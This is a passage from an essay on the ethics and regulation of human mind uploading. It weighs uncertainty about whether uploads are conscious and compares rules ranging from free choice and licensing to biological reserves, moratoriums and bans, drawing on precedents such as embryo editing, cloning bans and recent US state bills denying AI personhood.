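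With a k this large, neither waiting nor a reserve seems worthwhile. At p = 0.8, learning the truth would still add only 0.2, but the upload future would now have an expected value of 8 × 10¹⁴. If that future lasted a billion years, it would be worth waiting only about eight seconds to learn the truth. Leaving biological humans just the Sun, one star out of 10¹³, would reduce the expected value by 80 and could add at most 0.2.

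This is compatible with Bostrom's claim that a little more safety is worth millions of years of delay, because he means safety that makes the vast future itself more likely. Waiting millions of years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance that uploads were conscious by one percentage point, for instance because engineers learned which hardware to use. Waiting would have almost no value if the only thing people could do with what they learned was stay biological.

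One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and a large risk can always be divided into many small ones that each fall below it. Another response is to cap how valuable a future can be. If no future could be worth more than 100 times the biological one, p would have to be above 1 percent. But then, once enough happy people exist, creating more adds no value, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks each life matters equally.

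Bostrom points out that even a 1 percent chance of an astronomically large good could have astronomical expected value. That may be right, but people have some idea what a 1 percent chance is. Nobody has a way to tell whether the probability that uploads are conscious is one in a million or one in a trillion, so it would be foolish to let everyone's fate depend on the difference.

### Whether anyone can give a probability

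Even ordinary values of p are doubtful. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median probability of 88 percent, and an average of 81 percent, that brain simulations could in principle have experiences. These figures are close to the 0.8 in the example, but the sample probably leaned towards people who believe in digital minds. One participant wrote, "I wonder how we even go about estimating the in-principle feasibilities."

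McClelland thinks any such estimate has a wide margin of error, which matters most if the decision depends on whether p is above some threshold. In the example, the threshold for converting is 0.2 when k is 5 and about 0.67 when k is 1.5. Someone who could say only that p was between 0.4 and 0.9 would know what to do in the first case but not in the second.

One cautious rule, which avoids probabilities, is to convert only if we're certain that uploads are conscious. McClelland criticises a similar rule for AI, which would forbid creating any machine that might be conscious. He says people disagree about how uncertain they should be, so they would also disagree about which machines the rule covers. A convinced functionalist might likewise say that we are already certain enough about faithful uploads. The rule still has some use here, because people who deeply disagree about whether uploads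 are conscious might agree that not everyone is certain.

McClelland suggests asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is a question scientists can make progress on. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. We can answer no without knowing whether sharks are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. For uploads, this approach could help people estimate k, though it wouldn't reveal p. A faithful copy should have the states that correspond to joy and pain in the original, and researchers could check whether life as an upload produced more of one or the other. They could also check whether later edits had removed those states.

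### Disagreement about what matters

People also disagree about what the three futures are worth, which the example doesn't account for. In their book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider how to act when we don't know which moral theory is true. Where theories can be compared on a common scale, they recommend multiplying the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. They use other methods for theories that only rank options, or whose values can't be compared.

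Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a future of uploads is never more than twice as good as a biological one, and 1 percent sure that it could be 10¹⁵ times as good. If both views measure value on the same scale, the second will almost entirely determine which future looks better. This is the problem of tiny chances again, but with doubt about morality. One could deny that the two views share a scale, but then it isn't obvious how to combine them.

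An alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible it is, and the members bargain. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper suggests treating concern for existing people as one group in such a parliament, not as the whole truth. Members who wanted as many happy uploads as possible would lose very little by giving up 1 percent of resources, while those who thought uploads might be unconscious, or who valued human bodies for their own sake, would gain a great deal. The members might therefore agree on a reserve even though a simple calculation of expected value would count against it.

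## How strictly a society should restrain uploading

A society that wants to guard against both mistakes needs rules. The table compares six possible rules, from loosest to strictest. Some could apply together, such as licensing and a reserve.

| Rule | Mistake it guards against | Who loses by it | How to enforce it against a firm or country that defects | What would justify lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
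| Free choice for adults | Mistaken restraint | Everyone, if uploads feel nothing; people who refuse and can't compete | Punish only force and fraud | Nothing to lift; evidence that uploads feel nothing would justify a stricter rule |
| Licensing with informed consent | Faulty copies and ill-informed choices | People who can't afford a licensed clinic | Inspect clinics and withdraw licences; refuse to recognise foreign ones | A long record of accurate copies and well-treated uploads |
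| Destructive uploading only for the dying | Healthy people throwing their lives away | Healthy people who would have gained; people who die suddenly | Require doctors' certificates and prosecute clinics; customers can still go abroad | Good evidence that uploads are conscious |
| A guaranteed biological reserve | Losing human experience for good | Uploads that could have used the land and energy | Give the reserve power stations and defences of its own | Near certainty that uploads are conscious |
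| A moratorium until stated evidence arrives | Mistaken conversion, and making uploads that suffer | People who die while waiting | Control scanners and computer chips, by treaty if possible | The stated evidence |
| A permanent ban | The same, with no end date | Everyone whom uploading could ever have saved | The same controls, kept up for ever | Nothing, under its own terms |

### Free choice and the right to change oneself

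Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, defends a right to modify one's own body, which he derives from the rights to live and to seek happiness. He argues that people can exercise neither right unless they are free to act, and that they aren't free if someone else controls their bodies. Because thinking depends on the brain, he extends the right to changes in the brain. He has informed, consenting adults in mind, and the right is negative, so nobody may stop them from changing or force them to change, but nobody has to help them.

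Destructive uploading is a harder case than a tattoo or an implant. The upload may be somebody else, and a right to change oneself doesn't obviously cover dying and leaving a copy behind. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an article on Sandberg's work, compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

Sandberg also argues that an official's bad decision harms the whole society, while an individual's bad decision mostly harms that individual. This is usually a good reason to let people experiment, partly because others can see how the experiments turn out. But a billion people who uploaded could all be making the same mistake, and nobody would see it. The argument still counts against a worldwide ban, which would impose one mistake on everybody if uploads are conscious.

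The same right protects people who refuse to upload. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to cure disabled people to save money, although some of them have built their lives around their disabilities and don't want a cure. A government of uploads might take a similar view of people who still need food and hospitals. Sandberg's right would forbid it to upload them by force. But the right wouldn't entitle them to farmland, because a negative right doesn't oblige anyone to provide the means to exercise it.

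In *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, Sloat objects that an absolute right to modify the body could endanger future generations. Uploading is an example, because each person who uploads makes it slightly harder for the others to keep living and raising children in biological bodies. Free choice is therefore reasonable while few people upload, but it doesn't protect future generations if nearly everyone wants to.

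### What a licence could and could not do

A licensed clinic would have to show that its copies were accurate and that its customers knew what they were agreeing to. Their consent would be only partly informed, since the clinic couldn't tell them whether they would ever feel anything again, but it could say plainly that it didn't know. A regulator could also forbid clinics to advertise with testimonials from satisfied uploads, which would be persuasive but wouldn't show that the uploads were conscious.

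Although the customer can consent to uploading, the upload can't consent to being made. Chomanski (2022) illustrates the problem in *Sims and Vulnerability*, where a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a person with a good chance of a decent life if a man called Balthasar alone controls a device that can alter that person's mind or kill them. Balthasar could accept if everyone were perfectly just, but accepting would be wrong if everyone were cruel. Among real people, whether he should accept depends on what would stop him from abusing the device. Whoever controls an upload's computer has much the same power. McKenzie and colleagues note that this is a greater worry for people who think the emulation would be them.

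Chomanski considers licences, inspections and punishments, but points out that the officials enforcing them would be as imperfect as the people they watched. He cites research on child protection that found no effect of mandatory reporting and official investigations on children's well-being, and he finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He is more hopeful about competition. Uploads could earn money and pay companies to protect them, or choose their country of citizenship, and leave if they were treated badly.

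That would suit a successful upload with many customers. But an upload on a private server can't change its protector if its owner decides whom it may talk to. And if Hanson is right about wages, most uploads would have little money left to pay for protection. Chomanski admits that emulated animals couldn't buy protection, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same arrangement would probably help captive human uploads more than a market would.

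Even a perfect licensing system wouldn't prevent full conversion, because everyone could sign the consent form and upload at a clinic that followed every rule, leaving no biological humans.

### Uploading only for the dying

People who are about to die have little to lose if their upload feels nothing, so it makes sense to treat them differently from the healthy. To define who counts as dying, a law on uploading could use a test similar to those in assisted dying laws. In Oregon, where doctors have been able to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients since 1997, two doctors must agree that the patient is likely to die within six months. Some healthy people would presumably travel to a country with looser rules, as people already travel to Switzerland to end their lives.

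This rule does more to prevent extinction than it seems to, because most people who are dying have already had any children they are going to have. But it doesn't limit how many copies an upload may make. One dying lawyer could upload and make a million copies, and biological humans could lose their incomes as quickly as under free choice. The rule would also need to limit copying.

It also conflicts with advice about who should be uploaded first. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first uploads come from people of a suitable age with no physical brain damage or mental disorder. Somebody dying of heart failure might qualify, but somebody with a brain tumour or dementia wouldn't, and an accurate emulation would reproduce the damage. Part of the reason is safety, since a disturbed upload that ran quickly and copied itself could do a lot of harm. The paper suggests uploading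 several AI safety researchers together, so that one rogue emulation would matter less.

Relatives or insurers might push patients into uploading early. A waiting period and an independent doctor would help, but patients cannot wait long if their brains are to reach the laboratory in good condition.

### A reserve that its members can leave

A guaranteed reserve lets individuals upload while protecting the biological population as a whole. The difficulty is that children born there may later want to leave. Letting them go might empty the reserve, but making them stay would keep them in their bodies against their will, which Sandberg's right forbids.

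A society should probably guarantee land and energy to people who remain biological, and leave everyone free to upload. Communities with large families could survive many of their members uploading, provided that nobody took the land of those who stayed.

Guarantees of this kind have a poor record when one side is much stronger. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

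A reserve would therefore be safer if it held something the uploads couldn't easily take, such as its own power stations, and if several countries each had a reserve. Because a small reserve costs a rich society little, the evidence needed to abolish it should be much stronger than the evidence needed to let more people upload. Even if it were abolished, its inhabitants would keep their homes like anyone else.

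### Moratoriums and the evidence that would end them

The rules on editing human embryos are a useful precedent for uploading, since the changes pass to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. The following March, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others proposed a moratorium in *Nature*. Countries would allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries, judged the use justified and found broad support for it at home.

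No global treaty followed, but most countries were already against the practice. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. Although the rules didn't stop He, they made following his example much less attractive.

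Scientists can say what would make embryo editing safer, such as checking embryos for unintended changes and following edited animals through their lives. They could set similar standards for how accurately an upload remembers its past. But they don't know of any result that would show the upload was conscious, so a moratorium that waited for proof of consciousness would in effect be a permanent ban.

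A better approach, borrowed from the Cogitate experiment, would be for functionalists and biological naturalists to write down in advance which findings would change their minds, and by how much. The moratorium could then end in stages. For instance, strong evidence for integrated information theory might justify uploads on brain-like chips but not on ordinary computers. A fixed expiry date would also force the legislature to vote again, even if no evidence had arrived.

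The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium for nearly the opposite reason. He worries that machines will be conscious and will suffer. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes his 2003 argument that no ethics committee would let scientists create mentally impaired infants for research. He says the first conscious machines might be like such infants, but without political representation. In 2021 he proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The moratorium could be changed as knowledge improves, but governments have not adopted it.

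Metzinger fears that uploads will have experiences and Baum fears that they won't, but both could support a pause on uploading. They would disagree about when to end it. If scientists somehow showed that uploads feel nothing, Metzinger would lose his reason for the pause, while Baum's would become decisive. A law that paused uploading "until we understand consciousness" would hide this disagreement, so the legislature would have to state which risk each finding was supposed to settle.

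### What the ban on cloning people can teach

No practice has come closer to a permanent worldwide ban than human reproductive cloning. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the Council of Europe drew up a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It allows no exceptions, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. The United Nations tried to write a worldwide treaty but failed because countries agreed on banning cloned babies but not on whether to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States has no federal law specifically against reproductive cloning.

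People would be under far more pressure to break a ban on uploading than to break the laws against human cloning. That patchwork of laws seems to have held, since nobody has ever produced good evidence of a cloned human, but cloning doesn't offer most people anything they want. A clone starts life as a baby with none of the original's memories, and it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep. An upload might offer an escape from death, or an expert worker who could be copied for the price of a computer. Chomanski warns that outlawing emulations could leave the business to unscrupulous people on a black market.

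The failed treaty also suggests where negotiations over uploading would stall. Countries might agree to forbid copying a whole person but disagree about emulating pieces of human brain to study epilepsy.

A permanent ban makes sense to someone who is certain that no computer could ever be conscious. For anyone less certain, a moratorium offers the same protection as long as the legislature keeps renewing it, and the legislature can end it if the evidence changes.

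### Enforcing a limit

Scanning is the easiest stage of uploading to control. With present methods, scanning a human brain would take so many electron microscopes that a government would have little trouble noticing, though better technology will make scans harder to detect. Once the first upload is running, anyone who steals the file can run it too, and inspectors have to watch computers instead of laboratories. A moratorium should therefore cover scanning whole human brains as well as running uploads.

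Firms depend on suppliers, banks and customers, so a government has many ways to punish one that defects, but countries are harder to punish. Other countries could refuse to sell a defector advanced chips, as the United States has refused to sell some to China since 2022, though smugglers have got around those controls. They could also refuse to buy anything unlicensed uploads had made, which would remove much of the profit. Neither measure would work for long if the uploads soon became productive enough for the defector to do without foreign trade. Given the competitive pressure Bostrom describes, a limit is most likely to last if the major powers agree on it before any of them has a working upload.

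### Slowing the science

In Scientific American, Baum asks whether society should slow down neuroscience and brain imaging themselves. He sees a case for waiting until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea, because it could be too late to decide once the technology exists. But the delay would harm patients, and he expects society to have several decades, or perhaps centuries, to think about it. He accepts that some lines of research may eventually need to be restricted.

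A narrow restriction would hinder medicine much less than a broad one. Doctors need to know how neurons signal and how epilepsy spreads, and surgeons designing implants for blind people need to know how the brain handles vision. None of them needs to slice up a person's entire brain and run a copy of that person, so a society could forbid that and leave almost all of neuroscience alone.

This wouldn't satisfy people who worry about partial emulations. Companies might learn from models of parts of the brain how to build more powerful AI long before anyone could copy a person, and that AI could be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. That would be a reason to slow emulation research regardless of what uploads feel.

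A more radical proposal is to avoid learning how the brain produces consciousness. Scientists would probably need that knowledge to build a device that detects consciousness, but someone could also use it to make conscious software, copy it easily and let enormous numbers of artificial minds suffer. Supporters would leave most neuroscience alone, but they would treat some discoveries like research that could help people make biological weapons, monitoring the work and restricting publication. Someone who thinks artificial consciousness is very unlikely could still support this, because so many minds could suffer if it turned out to be possible.

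For uploading, the proposal would probably make things worse. People could emulate a brain without understanding why brains have experiences, so uploads could arrive anyway, and it would be harder to judge whether they were conscious. The missing knowledge might be what people needed to prevent a mistaken conversion. It also seems nearly impossible to keep a scientific discovery secret forever. It would be more useful to publish results that help people recognise consciousness and be careful with detailed instructions for producing it, although the two may be hard to separate.

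### Two kinds of caution

As long as we don't know whether uploads feel anything, people shouldn't rely on them to carry human experience forward, and shouldn't hurt them either. These rules can seem inconsistent, because people would be treating uploads as if they felt nothing in one case and as if they were people in the other.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, works out the second rule for animals, proposing a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat emulated ones. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, he said it may be best to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental processes" as the original. Pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so researchers shouldn't pinch an emulated mouse's tail either. They could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. He would extend the same benefit of the doubt to human uploads.

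This rule is about how to behave, so people can follow it without believing that the mouse feels pain. A hunter who hears rustling in a bush shouldn't shoot, because it might be a person. If she has broken her leg, she also shouldn't count on whatever is in the bush to get help, because it might be a deer. Her choices are consistent because each avoids the worse mistake.

A society could protect uploads without assuming that they are conscious. It could make it a crime to torture an upload, delete it without its consent or copy it in secret. Sandberg suggests that uploads should have strict privacy and a legal right to the hardware they run on, which is in a sense their body, and that encryption might protect them from tampering. The same society could keep its biological reserve and refuse to count uploads as replacements for the people in it. The law might state that it protects uploads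 although nobody has established that they are conscious, so that later generations don't treat the protection as evidence of consciousness.

Political rights are more difficult. In Live Science, Sandberg asks how to share out votes when someone could copy themselves to get more. If every copy had a vote, uploads could quickly abolish the reserve. Copies could be protected from harm without each having a vote, as children are. Adult uploads would understandably resent being compared to children, and one vote for each original person might be a fairer compromise.

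Sandberg expects people to start getting relevant evidence once they can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. That seems too hopeful, because a faithful copy would say yes whether or not it was conscious. The chance to ask is therefore a poor reason to build one. An emulation's complaints could still matter, since an upload that begs for something to stop should get the benefit of the doubt.

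### Where the two kinds of caution collide

Suppose police raid a firm's data centre during a moratorium on uploading and find a thousand illegal uploads at work. Leaving them running would reward the firm and weaken the moratorium, but deleting them might be mass killing. Even someone who thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that uploads are conscious should see deleting them as comparable, in expectation, to killing 200 people.

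The police could pause the uploads and store them. A paused upload doesn't suffer, and nothing is lost if it later starts again. But Sandberg's question of whether to end unwanted emulations or store them indefinitely has no comfortable answer, because an upload that nobody ever restarts has lost as much as a deleted one. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, in his book *The Hidden Spring*, suggests switching off the first sentient machine, patenting the method, and letting a group of experts decide whether to switch it on again. This is sensible only if the experts actually meet and are willing to restart the machine.

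A fairer policy would be to run confiscated uploads on public computers, stop them from making copies, and punish the people who made them. The uploads could run slowly to save energy. They wouldn't feel slowed down, but they would find it hard to talk to their families. The firm would lose its workers and profits. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by making so many uploads that no decent government would dare to shut it down.

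This policy would take a lot of resources if criminals made millions of uploads. If keeping them running meant taking the reserve's land, the two kinds of caution would conflict. Storing the uploads long-term would then be the least bad option, because they could be restarted later and storage doesn't use up the resources that biological humans need. The same reasoning counts against bombing a data centre in a defecting country when cutting off the country's chip supply might be enough.

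Exact duplicates may be an exception. Kent asks whether living an identical life many times is worth many times as much as living it once, or no more. If it's worth no more, deleting one of two copies with exactly the same experiences would destroy very little. But real uploads would start to differ as soon as they received different messages, so the exception would rarely apply for long.

Research also creates a conflict, because engineers normally build many versions of a model and throw away the ones that don't work, but a bad copy of a human brain might be a confused or frightened person. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems on the way to whole brain emulation. Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and is unsure whether they could store one while trying to make a better version. A moratorium on human uploads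 avoids this problem but delays what people could learn from them. Experiments with emulated flies and mice would carry a smaller risk of the same kind, which researchers can reduce by stopping an emulation when it shows signs of distress.

### Whether current law would cover an upload

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or passed laws against recognising AI as conscious, as a legal person or as having moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee's among those passed. Tennessee's legislature approved the bill, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), but AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that it was waiting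 for the governor's signature on April 26, and the Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. The bill would exclude AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

Ohio's legislators seem to have been thinking of chatbots. According to Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, the bill's sponsor wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. But the bill's wording is much broader. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI "nonsentient" and defines it as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including learning or problem solving. The fuller text in *Ohio House Bill 469* adds that the system produces its outputs by algorithms, rules or "other computational methods".

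An upload on a digital computer fits every part of this definition because it is software, can learn and solve problems, and works by computation. A lawyer could object that an upload thinks rather than simulates thinking, but a judge would be unlikely to settle the dispute between Searle and the functionalists to interpret one word. The bill also explicitly excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person", so it wouldn't help to argue that the upload was the same person as the dead original. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The laws in Idaho and Utah deny personhood to inanimate objects as well as to AI, which would make it even harder to argue that an upload is exempt.

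After destructive uploading, the original would probably be legally dead, and their heirs would inherit their house. Because the upload wouldn't be a legal person, it ordinarily couldn't own property, including the computer it ran on, which Sandberg thinks it should own. Whoever owned the computer might be free to delete the upload.

These laws follow only the first kind of caution. They prevent anyone from counting uploads as people but do nothing for uploads that might suffer. A legislature could protect uploads without granting them personhood, as cruelty laws already do for animals. Chomanski warns that such laws can leave large gaps. The American Animal Welfare Act, for example, excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that scientists use most.

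The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently. That's a little strong, since a legislature can repeal any statute, but the laws have no expiry date, as a moratorium would, to make legislators reconsider. Declaring software nonsentient is also different from denying it a legal status, such as that of a property owner, because a vote can't determine whether an upload feels pain.

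*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with these laws have also adopted laws that treat embryos as people, and asks how legislators can justify the difference if the potential to become a person is what counts. An upload's family could argue more simply that their mother was a legal person last week and has the same memories and character today.

Gradual replacement would be the hardest case for these laws. A patient who has 1 percent of her brain replaced each month might end up as a program on a computer outside her skull, with her body still walking around. Under Ohio's definitions, she would be a natural person at the start and perhaps an AI system at the end, but they include no rule for when she would lose her right to own a house.
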